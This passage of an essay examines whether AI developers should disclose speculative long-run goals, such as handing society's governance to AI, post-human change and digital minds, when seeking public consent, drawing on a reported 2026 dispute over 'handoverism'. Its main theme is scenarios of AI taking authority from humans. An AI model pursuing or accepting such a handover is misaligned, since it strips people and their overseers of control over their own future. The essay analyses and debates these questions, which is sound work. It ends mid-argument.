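# Should AI developers disclose speculative long-run goals when they seek public consent for deployment?

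## What consent is being sought, and what could be disclosed

AI developers depend on other people's permission. Regulators clear products, towns vote on data centres, agencies choose suppliers and users accept terms. Many AI company leaders also expect, or hope for, far larger changes than their applications describe. Suppose a developer asks a state to approve AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for handling benefit claims. The application covers accuracy, privacy and cost. But the developer's leaders expect to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and think it will transform society. Are they obliged to tell the state about that expectation before it decides?

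Events in California in late 2026 partly resembled this case. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wrote of deliberate choices about "the kind of world we want to build", in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Four days later, OpenAI announced a statewide agreement in *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*, which describes tools for reviewing documents, managing budgets and spending less time on administration. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* that state and local agencies pay no monthly fee per user and half price for usage, with no minimum commitment.

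California was acting as a customer there, buying software for its staff, and did not license autonomous agents. OpenAI's leaders had not hidden their expectations, which anyone could read on the company's website. The narrower question, for most large developers, is whether such public statements have reached the official who signs the contract or the resident whose claim the software will help process.

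A speculative long-run goal is an uncertain outcome, years away, that a developer or its leaders hope for or plan towards. Cures for diseases would qualify, and few people would object to them. The disputed goals concern who or what is in charge. One is a post-human future, in which the leading beings are no longer biological humans as we know them. Another is a large digital population of minds running on computers, which could be AI systems or copies of human minds and might have moral status. A third is handover, the deliberate transfer of authority over society's direction from humans to AI. Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and none of these outcomes follows automatically from it.

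### Three kinds of permission

Regulatory approval is formal permission from a public body to build, train, sell or operate something. Officials or legislators give it on behalf of people, most of whom never hear of the application. They can usually withdraw it, but only on grounds and by procedures set by law, and withdrawing it gets harder once a public service relies on the product.

A state's approval can bind its residents without showing that they agreed to anything, so it should not be treated as the sum of many individual consents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of governments changing traffic rules in ways that affect accident rates on a large scale, which hardly anyone thinks requires each citizen's prior agreement. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) recounts Hanna Pitkin's objection to John Locke's older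 idea that government rests on the consent of the governed. She argued that if merely living in a country counts as tacit consent, people who consent and people who do not end up under the same rules, so consent makes no difference to which rules apply.

Social licence is informal, revocable acceptance of an activity by the people it affects. It rarely has a clear start date. Residents, workers and patients can withdraw it at any time by protesting, voting, striking or refusing to use the service, though a protest against a data centre achieves less after construction than during the planning application.

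The third kind is individual acceptance of terms, usually by clicking "I agree". It comes from what privacy scholars call notice and choice, in which a firm tells people what information it will take and asks them to accept. Singh traces this doctrine to Alan Westin's work in the 1960s. People accept nearly anything this way, because the terms are complicated and not open to negotiation. They can close the account later, and under the European Union's data protection law they can also withdraw consent to the processing of their personal data at any time. Withdrawal does not undo much, however. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?* that the influence of someone's data stays in a trained model unless the developer retrains it, and some may remain even then. A resident whose benefits office uses an AI system may have no terms to accept.

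Whether people can withdraw a permission affects how much they need to know when they give it. A town that can easily change its mind next year can learn about a developer's distant plans as they unfold, but if the first permission is hard to reverse, the town needs to hear about those plans before granting it.

### What makes consent valid

Informed consent usually requires that the person giving it is competent, agrees freely, has been told what matters to the decision, and has not been misled by the party seeking consent. Singh lists this last condition separately, as honesty.

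The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* defines competence as the ability to make the particular decision at hand. By that definition, a legislative committee may be well able to judge a claims system but not know what to do with a prediction about superintelligence. Some would therefore keep the prediction out of the hearing, but the committee's difficulty is equally a reason to give it better advice.

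Consent given under coercion is not free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent roughly defines coercion as threatening people that refusal will leave them much worse off than they are now, or than they ought to be. A company that says it will otherwise build its data centre elsewhere is bargaining hard, but it is not coercing the town in this sense. An agency that can no longer manage its records without one supplier is in a weaker position than the town, and telling it more about the supplier's aims would not by itself give it an alternative.

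Most of the argument concerns consent's information condition. Nobody can disclose everything, so there has to be a test of materiality to determine whether a fact matters enough to a reasonable decider that the other side must disclose it. Medical law has rival versions of this test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent, ignorance that comes purely from the early state of the science does not invalidate a patient's consent. By analogy, no one can fault a developer for failing to disclose a future it cannot foresee, so a complaint would have to concern what the developer already believes or intends.

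How far the medical analogy applies is disputed. The same entry notes that most commercial transactions carry no legal duty to disclose all relevant information or to check that the other side has understood it. A state buying software might therefore expect less candour than a surgical patient does. But unlike an ordinary buyer, the state is also deciding for people who are not party to the sale.

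A person consents to an act *under a certain description*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts it. One of the open philosophical problems listed in Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) is what determines which actions someone's consent permits. Pistilli and Trevelin give the case of an actor who records their voice for audiobooks, where the resulting model could also produce political endorsements in that voice. Similarly, the deployment of the benefits agents might be accurately described both as "a tool for sorting claims" and as "the first stage in moving public administration to machines". An official who agrees to it under the first description has not obviously agreed to it under the second. Seeking approval for one part of a larger plan so that no one ever assesses the whole is known as project splitting.

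### Goals, forecasts, tolerated outcomes and opinions

"The company believes AI will end up running the government" could report four quite different things, and arguments about disclosure often slide between them.

| What the developer holds | Meaning | An example concerning handover |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted goal | An outcome the organisation has decided to work towards | The company funds a programme to move public budgeting from officials to AI |
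| Forecast | What it expects to happen, whether or not it wants it | Its analysts expect governments to delegate most decisions within twenty years |
| Tolerated outcome | A result it does not seek but would accept rather than stop | It would keep selling agents even if officials had ceased to overrule them |
| Private opinion | What a founder or employee thinks, without the organisation having acted on it | An engineer thinks AI would govern better than people do |

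Real documents mix goals, forecasts and tolerated outcomes. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) states a goal, to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and a forecast, that the behaviour of advanced systems will become increasingly difficult to predict. It also includes something close to a tolerated outcome, since Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI has to give up some user empowerment for more resilience against danger. Other statements are hard to classify. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that limits on superintelligence "can increase over time" as confidence in safety grows and human capabilities improve. It is unclear from that statement whether OpenAI is aiming for AI far above human level or would tolerate it.

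The reasons for disclosure are strongest for goals the developer has already adopted, because those goals guide what it does. A company that intends to automate budgeting will design its claims software with that goal in mind, deciding which approvals to make optional and which records to keep. A state that knows about the goal can ask for different terms. The developer can also report an adopted goal without doing any research.

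It is harder to decide whether developers should disclose forecasts. The state can commission its own, and a duty to disclose every expectation would overwhelm officials with guesswork. But some forecasts rest on unreleased models and internal test results, which the state can learn about only from the developer. Timing also matters, because a developer's expectation that its agents will outperform caseworkers within three years bears directly on a five-year contract, while a guess about the next century probably does not.

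Outcomes that a developer would tolerate seldom appear in its plans, because nobody is working towards them. They are still worth asking about, because somebody else needs the power to stop a developer where it would not stop itself. But leaders may not know what they would accept until the moment comes, and they cannot disclose a decision they have not made, even if they have a duty to disclose.

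Private opinions have the weakest claim to disclosure. People at a firm of several thousand hold many views of the future, and requiring the firm to report them would intrude on employees while telling the public little about what the firm will do. But opinions can matter when the people who hold them have power, and the dispute among AI companies in November 2026 over handover concerned beliefs of this kind. A founder who controls the board can turn a private hope into company policy without announcing it. When deciding whose opinions should be disclosed, control over decisions seems a better test than seniority or strength of conviction.

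### From lying to volunteering

How a developer uses its knowledge matters as much as the kind of knowledge it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. An executive who approves plans to extend the company's agents beyond sorting claims, then tells a hearing a week later that there are no such plans, is lying. A sincere prediction that no caseworker will lose a job is not a lie, even if it turns out to be wrong. The definition is harder to apply to companies, because a spokesperson may sincerely repeat a claim that the person who wrote the briefing did not believe.

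A true statement can mislead people. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She truthfully replies that the former boyfriend has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. A developer asked whether agents will ever decide claims alone might answer that a caseworker signs off on every decision in the pilot, even though it has internally scheduled the sign-off to end in the second year.

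Omission can have the same effect. Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. A few writers go further and call such withholding a lie, though the traditional definition of a lie requires a statement. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, distinguishes withholding information from deception, which roughly means intentionally causing false beliefs. On that view, whether a developer deceives officials by leaving its long-run goals out of an application depends on what the officials believe and whether the developer is counting on them to believe it.

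Simple silence is further along the spectrum. No one has asked about long-run goals, the form has no box for them, and the developer has done nothing to create a false impression. But silence can still count as an answer in some contexts. In the 1987 California case *People v. Meza*, a prospective juror failed to raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as a negative statement and found him guilty of perjury. Leaving a space blank under "planned extensions of this system" could likewise amount to answering "no".

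Silence also raises a problem when someone else makes the reassuring statement. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) described an earlier agreement, for half-price use of Anthropic's assistant Claude, as ensuring that AI supports public employees' work and does not replace it. If a supplier under such an agreement privately expected its products to do most office work within a few years, the state's assurance could be true of the agreement and still give employees a false impression of their prospects. The supplier should not lie, but it is much less clear whether it should correct a false impression that it did not create.

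At the far end, a developer volunteers an account of its long-run aims in its application. Ethicists consider some of these forms of conduct much worse than others. The entry on informed consent notes that outright lies surely remain forbidden even where it is reasonable not to inform a patient at all, and concludes that consent may involve several requirements of differing strictness. California's attorney general accused OpenAI of misleading the public in a lawsuit filed in November 2026, but Constantin says the accusation concerns the company's testing. Assessing such an accusation requires no special theory of long-run disclosure. Omission and silence about distant aims are the harder cases.

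### Four positions

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems need strong public oversight. People who accept this can still disagree about what developers should tell the public, and when.

Some argue that developers owe full disclosure, including of their distant aims, to anyone whose permission they seek. Some defenders of this position rely on the publicity principle, the view that a policy affecting others is wrong if it could succeed only while kept from them. Supporters of staged communication think developers should tell the public about near-term matters first and more distant possibilities later, as these become clearer or closer. Others argue that disclosure is not enough, because no company has the standing to pursue a change on this scale without a collective decision. Still others see little point in regulating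 developers' hopes, or even asking about them, because competition, governments and the behaviour of the systems themselves will have more influence on what happens in the long run.

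## What developers and safety groups have said about the long-run future

Much of what a full-disclosure rule would require is already public. In 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published about ten thousand words on the good that AI could do, and in January 2026 he published a 38-page essay on its dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI has blogged about humans merging with machines. Elon Musk, whose companies develop the Grok models, has described humanity as the thing that starts up superintelligence. Outside the companies, bloggers and safety researchers publicly debate whether AI should one day run the world.

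Most of these statements appeared on personal websites, on podcasts, in newsletters or on X, where the audience already follows the industry. The press reports some of them more widely. Axios received Amodei's January essay in advance and summarised it in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) on the day it came out. But nobody attached the essay to an application. An official considering a claims system would have to know that the essay existed, find it, and then work out which sentences indicate what the supplier will do. Even people who study these texts closely find that last step hard, as a public argument in November 2026 showed.

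### Handover

In *AI*, a newsletter essay on handover, Parekh (2026) writes that supporters picture humanity passing control of its future to machines "gently, and by choice". Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in Silicon Valley, sorts the possible forms of handover in *Against Against Handover*. Parekh names five of them: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

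Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads Alexander as favouring God. In that version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned (that it has the aims they wanted it to have), and then let it choose a direction for itself and everyone else. On this reading, Alexander prefers that outcome only if the alignment work has succeeded, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever check whether it has. Alexander's phrase "to our own satisfaction" also does not specify who does the checking, and a state would want to know whether "our" included its citizens.

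Teslo finds the most concrete account of handover in *AI 2040*, a proposal by some prominent members of the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers and campaigners who try to prevent AI catastrophes. The proposal does not bind any developer, so officials would be wrong to read it as a supplier's plan. It also does not represent the views of all safety groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, notes that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has warned about the risks of such a handover. Apollo wants governments to receive reports on how much of the relevant work AI companies have automated.

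Company leaders have written less directly about who should be in charge. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as an attempt to imagine a civilisation that had survived the arrival of powerful AI and was using it well, with large advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. Most of the 2024 essay expresses hopes that few people would dispute, but one passage sketches a possible economy in which superintelligent systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Axios). Amodei added that the distribution could be "derived from human values".

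Amodei floated this kind of economy as one possibility, and the passage does not present it as Anthropic's plan. But deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do, so such an economy would move a great deal of authority to machines, whether or not anybody called it a handover.

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei predicts that humanity will soon hold "almost unimaginable power" and doubts that its institutions are mature enough for it. He calls this passage "inevitable" and wants a plan for getting through it safely. He also argues that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He writes more about what he expects and fears than about which decisions he would leave to people once the danger had passed.

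OpenAI's leaders have explicitly opposed handover. In the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Altman, speaking alongside Greg Brockman at a *New York Times* conference in November, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Their joint proposal of 30 November appeared on OpenAI's website, so it is harder to dismiss as private opinion than a post on a personal blog. It commits them to seeking limits on superintelligence, but not to keeping those limits fixed as human capabilities grow.

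### Post-human change

Human capabilities can grow through better schools and software, or through changes to humans themselves. Enhancement means altering a body or brain with drugs, genes or devices so that it does more than a healthy human one. Uploading would mean running a working copy of someone's brain on a computer. Merging lies somewhere between the two and joins a living brain to a machine so closely that they think together.

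Altman wrote about humans merging with machines in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, two years before he became OpenAI's chief executive. He thought a merge was probably the best case for humanity. Otherwise, he guessed, people would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He used "merge" very broadly, though, to cover anything from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. A person could favour such friendships without wanting anyone to become post-human.

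Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) is milder than his 2017 post. Cohen (2026), in *Don't go quietly into the AI night*, highlights the 2025 post's forecast that intelligence will become "wildly abundant". Altman also predicted that many people would go on living much as they do now, while some would choose to "plug in" to brain-computer interfaces. Together, the two posts suggest that he regards post-human change as likely and, in some forms, welcome. Neither shows that OpenAI has adopted such change as an aim.

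Musk's position has moved since 2014, when he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. Teslo quotes him saying more recently that it would be "a great success condition" for such a bootloader if superintelligence reached other stars, and takes this as a sign that he has accepted the idea. Mills reports that Musk still expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, and that he has backed technology to link brains with computers so that humans keep an advantage. The recent bootloader remark and the Labrador remark are compatible if the first is a judgement about what would count as success and the second is a forecast of an outcome he is trying to improve. They would still matter to anyone deciding how much to rely on him, because he controls his companies.

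A few people want AI to replace humanity. This view, usually called successionism, holds that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose. Teslo considers Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man* the best account of it. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, but thinks the position is uncommon. By contrast, Dean Ball, who leads a small team on long-run questions at OpenAI, hopes that people will use AI to become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded".

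### Digital populations

Making another digital mind would mean copying a file and finding a computer to run it on, so a population of them could grow far faster than a human one. A simple division gives the upper limit:

number of minds = available computing power ÷ computing power per mind

Neither quantity is known for the future, so these figures are assumptions. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, roughly the rate of a leading data-centre chip in 2023. Suppose also that they run only digital minds, and that one mind working at human speed needs 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. Together the chips would perform 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations a second, enough for 20 million minds.

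The requirement per mind is the weakest of these assumptions, because it concerns software that nobody has written. The same chips would support 200,000 minds if each needed a hundred times the assumed amount, or two billion if each needed a hundredth of it.

If computing power doubles every year, that ten-thousandfold spread changes when a given population becomes possible by only about thirteen years. Growing from 20 million minds to a billion would take less than six years. Shortages of electricity, chip memory or money would slow this down, and most owners of chips will have other uses for them.

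Amodei reached similar numbers in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he imagined the hardware that trained one model running millions of copies of it. He counted the copies as workers because he was interested in how much they could get done. This calculation can't show whether any of the copies would feel anything, and if none did, they would not be a population in the moral sense.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people about digital minds in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to count only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to be well or badly off. Participants gave probabilities and explained their reasoning. They were 18 people who studied digital minds, 18 who worked on AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists or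 other academic specialists, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

The median participant put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%. The median probability that they would be created was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad then asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system created no later than 2040. Under that assumption, the median estimates were that digital minds would match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. This is close to the result of the division with yearly doubling, although the survey asked about welfare capacity and the division gives a number of individuals.

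Caviola and Saad warn that their survey may underrepresent people who think machine consciousness is nonsense. They recruited through digital minds research groups, academic networks and AI policy organisations, and such skeptics are less likely to belong to any of these or to accept the invitation. They cite a larger survey of AI researchers and members of the American public, in which both groups' median answers also put a 50% chance at 2050. The recruitment may therefore not have distorted that figure much, but the more striking forecast about a billion humans' worth of welfare has no such support.

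Only two of the 67 participants said they worked in industry, so the survey is very weak evidence of what developers intend. Participants expected companies to lead the production of digital minds in the first decade, but they split over whether anyone would create them on purpose or whether they would emerge as a by-product of other work. Caviola and Saad observed in 2025 that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have publicly acknowledged that digital minds could arise on the current path. For most developers, a digital population seems to be an outcome they might tolerate more than a goal they have adopted, so a form that covered only goals would leave it out.

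### Two rival essays with one structure

Altman and Amodei compete for customers and criticise each other in public, but their essays about the future are similar. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published within weeks of each other in late 2024. It examines how wording and omission give a speaker authority, and identifies four rhetorical techniques that both essays use.

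Both authors say they are not prophets, but they still make prophecies. They treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of mental work, as the next stage of history. They acknowledge real dangers but predict a good outcome. Both present firms like their own as essential to that outcome without mentioning those firms' commercial interests.

The appeal to history matters most for consent, because an aim can be stated openly and still be presented as inevitable, which gives readers no occasion to refuse it. Barkett goes further and thinks that such essays help create their writers' authority as stewards of everyone's future, which a rule about the essays' contents would leave in place. Disclosure rules might be a remedy if the essays only presented interests that the companies already had.

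The evidence for this is thin. Barkett examined two essays and did not compare them with visionary essays by people who don't run AI companies, so some of the four moves may be common to the genre. Barkett grants that imitation and shared market pressures could explain part of the resemblance, and that a close reading cannot show whether the essays persuaded anyone. The narrower finding that two rivals describe the future in much the same way seems right and is easy to check against the texts.

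### The dispute of November 2026

The November argument began with a lecture Ball gave at Harvard on 22 October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported his claim that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which machines take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said researchers mostly agree that AI will exceed human abilities and infer that it will then be better at running institutions. He called this a "silent consensus" because people share a sense that this future is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

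Ball said that he despised the consensus and argued that its adherents may be wrong about how quickly AI ability turns into control. If someone who held it five or ten years ago had heard what today's systems can do, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment and much more loss of human power than has occurred. He admitted that he could be wrong too. If companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors, he said, many foundations of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

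Teslo's essay followed on 11 November, three weeks after Teslo moved to San Francisco. It opens with a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big companies. He expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome", but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and thought it was better than everyone dying. Teslo found such views common and insisted they were sincere, not marketing.

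In the terms used earlier, the man was forecasting an outcome he would tolerate. One conversation is weak evidence of how many others agree, and three weeks is not long. But the conversation is good evidence that at least some people building these systems have expectations about who will govern, and that product announcements leave these out.

A week later, Ball published a version of his lecture on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He states at the top that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. The disclaimer was routine, because Ball had announced in August, in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), that posts on the blog would generally express only their authors' opinions. An essay against handover on a company's website therefore doesn't commit the company to that view, any more than an engineer's remark in favour of handover commits it to the opposite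 one.

By then the word "handoverism" was spreading. Parekh credits the venture capitalist Bill Gurley with bringing it to a much larger audience on 16 November, days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

In the Axios story, published on 25 November, Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions who said some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She did not say how many. She also reported on a product slide, several years old, that had come out in litigation and described the better world the company hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

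The story set this beside remarks by Amodei. In February he told *The New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he said that AI systems would come to lead scientific research and give orders to humans. Mills also included his view that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, and Anthropic's reply that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

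The story presented rivals as holding the opposing view. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman had said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Ball told Mills that the silent consensus was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles and that some people there did think it was good.

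Amodei answered the same day in a long post on X, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will". *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes his claim to have written hundreds of pages in which the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI is a constant theme. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the phrase Altman had used.

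He then distinguished governing from doing tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He said his views on automating such tasks were mixed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that such automation is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". He accepted that some deployments might have to slow or stop while people adjusted to losing jobs, and that companies might need limits on letting AI build the next generation of AI.

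Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance works well for cars and cancer drugs, but less well for decisions made by public offices. Deciding whether someone qualifies for housing support is a task, but it is also an exercise of state power over that person. If agents make a million such decisions and officials stop overruling them, the state may have handed over part of its authority without holding a vote on governance. Some of Amodei's earlier examples, such as autonomous weapons and the distribution of resources, are similarly hard to classify. Anyone seeking a commitment from him that a state could use would have to ask which public decisions count as tasks.

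Amodei also accused his competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", that is, repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products as everyone else. Constantin reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. Castro observed that Altman's position is much like Amodei's stated one. Everyone in the argument had something to gain from it. Anthropic had been a listed company for a week, and its accusers included people at competing firms.

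An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting, which had covered Anthropic's response at length. The two sides contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Amodei denied holding a view, while the story's main claim was about some of his employees. A chief executive can oppose rule by AI, and train his products accordingly, while many of his staff expect it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. However, those remarks mostly concern particular kinds of decision, and "surrendering free will" is a harsh description of them.

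Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely in his newsletter, thought the Axios framing was uncharitable and found Amodei's denial consistent with everything else he had said in public. The closest Mowshowitz came to finding contrary evidence was a 2023 slide from a presentation on Anthropic's safety policy, which may be the slide that Mills described. Mowshowitz doubted that the slide had gone through full corporate approval, and it was not Amodei's own statement. His caution seems fair, since a court exhibit of that kind proves that somebody at the company once put the idea in those words, but not that the company adopted it.

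Staff views also differ within companies. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the silent consensus, and that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants humans to keep control. But another OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", wrote that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that organisations end up hastening it whatever their original goal.

Mowshowitz's view is bleaker than any of the official positions. He thinks the alternatives to handover that he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence. He also thinks most AI companies know that handover is unwanted, have no better plan, and speak vaguely about democracy while hoping a solution will appear. If he is right, a company that answered sincerely when asked about its long-run aim might say it doesn't have one. That answer would be informative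 to a regulator, but few applicants would volunteer it.

*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) reopened the matter on 5 December. Williams thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, but relies more on explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He argues that the view is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, which has considerable influence at the company. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with more support inside AI companies. That estimate is weak evidence because it is one observer's impression.

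Williams's stronger point is that other leaders' statements matter because those leaders help decide what the company does. But an outsider who infers a goal from essays, despite a flat denial, is still guessing about a state of mind. An adopted goal would show up in product plans, budgets, contract terms and the instructions used in training. A public body could ask to see those without having to settle what Amodei privately believes.

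### Who hears which statement

Formal audiences have heard much less of this than newsletter readers have. Castro reports that in September 2026 Altman told the United Nations Security Council that autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control", and argued for human control and international oversight. He was warning about an outcome and proposing a policy to prevent it, and he did not need the Council's permission for deployment.

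At a United States Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that he had once written in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked him for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs in reply. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman then said it was that the industry would do significant harm to the world. The senators heard this answer because Blumenthal had raised the old blog post and Marcus had pressed the point.

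Permit applications are narrower still. A data-centre application typically covers land, power, water and noise, and none of the statements described here appeared in one.

| Venue | Example | What kind of statement it was | Who was likely to encounter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay by a company leader | Amodei's sketch of AI systems distributing resources | A possibility, not adopted as a plan | Readers of his website, and journalists |
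| Essay by an employee | Ball on the silent consensus | Personal opinion on a company website, with a disclaimer | People who follow AI policy |
| Essay by an outsider | Alexander on letting an aligned AI choose | A conditional preference that binds no company | Blog readers |
| Interview | Amodei on "life-critical" decisions | A leader's preference about certain decisions | A newspaper's audience |
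| Unnamed remarks to a writer | The AI builder who spoke to Teslo | A forecast, and an outcome he would tolerate | Newsletter readers |
| Court exhibit | The "god in a box" slide that Mills described | Internal wording of uncertain authority | Lawyers first, then readers of X and Axios |
| Speech to an international body | Altman at the Security Council | A warning, and a call for human control | Diplomats and news readers |
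| Legislative testimony | Altman before the Senate in 2023 | A general fear, given after prompting | Legislators |
| Permit application | None of these statements | Usually land, power, water and noise | Officials and residents |

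## The case that the full picture is owed

People who think developers must say what they are building towards can argue from the nature of consent:

1. Consent covers only what the person giving it understood.
2. A developer's purpose shapes what it builds next.
3. Nobody can undo some of the later steps.
4. So a developer that keeps silent about its purpose lacks valid consent even to the early steps.

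Suppose the developer of the benefits agents has decided to extend them from sorting claims to deciding them, and later to drafting the department's budget. The developer's application describes only the sorting, and an official approves it. By the time the developer proposes the budget work, the experienced caseworkers have left and the department's records are in the developer's format. The official could have refused easily only at the start, when she didn't know about the later plans.

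### Testing the argument

The principle that consent covers only what someone understood is too strict. The official doesn't understand how the developer trained its model, but that doesn't make her approval less valid. Defenders can narrow the principle to facts that would matter to her decision. A harder objection is that people consent to an act under a description, and she did approve the agents as a tool for sorting claims. On this reading, the developer's silence limits the permission to sorting but doesn't void it, and the developer can fix the problem by asking again before each extension of their use.

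A goal shapes what a company does next if the company has adopted it and budgeted for it, but a distant goal alone predicts much less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt frontier AI development, says in a footnote to its *2024 Communications Strategy* that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. OpenAI's leaders also want to build very capable systems. Yet MIRI campaigns for a shutdown while OpenAI trains models, so an official who knew only that both hoped for smarter-than-human AI could not predict what either would do next year. She would learn more from their intermediate plans. Competitors also affect what a company builds, whatever its founders wanted.

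Irreversible changes are often hard to spot because they happen gradually. Suppose the benefits office has 400 caseworkers, 15% of them leave each year, and the agents make it unnecessary to replace them. After four years, 400 × 0.85<sup>4</sup>, or about 209, remain, though no single year's loss looks irreversible. The state could prevent the loss by requiring the office to keep hiring and training people, but it would have to think of this when writing the contract, and it has more reason to if it knows the supplier's long-run goals.

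This suggests that the argument can be repaired by adding the premise that the early step makes the later ones harder to refuse, and that an official who knew the purpose might reasonably have turned down the early step or asked for different terms. If so, she was deciding whether to give up some of the state's freedom to refuse later, though she believed she was deciding only about software for sorting claims, so her approval of even the first step is defective.

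Immanuel Kant reasoned similarly about treaties in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). His first article holds that a peace treaty is invalid if it tacitly reserves grounds for a future war. Such a treaty would only be a truce, because one side's hidden reservation changes what the other side has obtained. A developer with a settled plan to extend its agents is in much the same position as the state with the reservation. But a founder who only hopes that AI will one day run governments has reserved nothing, and the official still has the claims system she thought she was getting.

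On the repaired argument, therefore, consent is void only where the developer has adopted a plan, the early step helps to lock that plan in, and knowing about the plan could have changed the official's decision. The argument also gives the developer a reason to tell her about forecasts and private hopes, but failing to do so does not void her consent.

### Kant, Rawls and publicity

The publicity principle offers a second argument for disclosure, which does not depend on exactly what the official understood. Later in the same essay, Kant proposed that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) translates it. A maxim is the policy a person acts on. Kant reasoned that if I cannot admit my policy without provoking everyone to oppose it, they must be opposing it because it threatens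 them with injustice.

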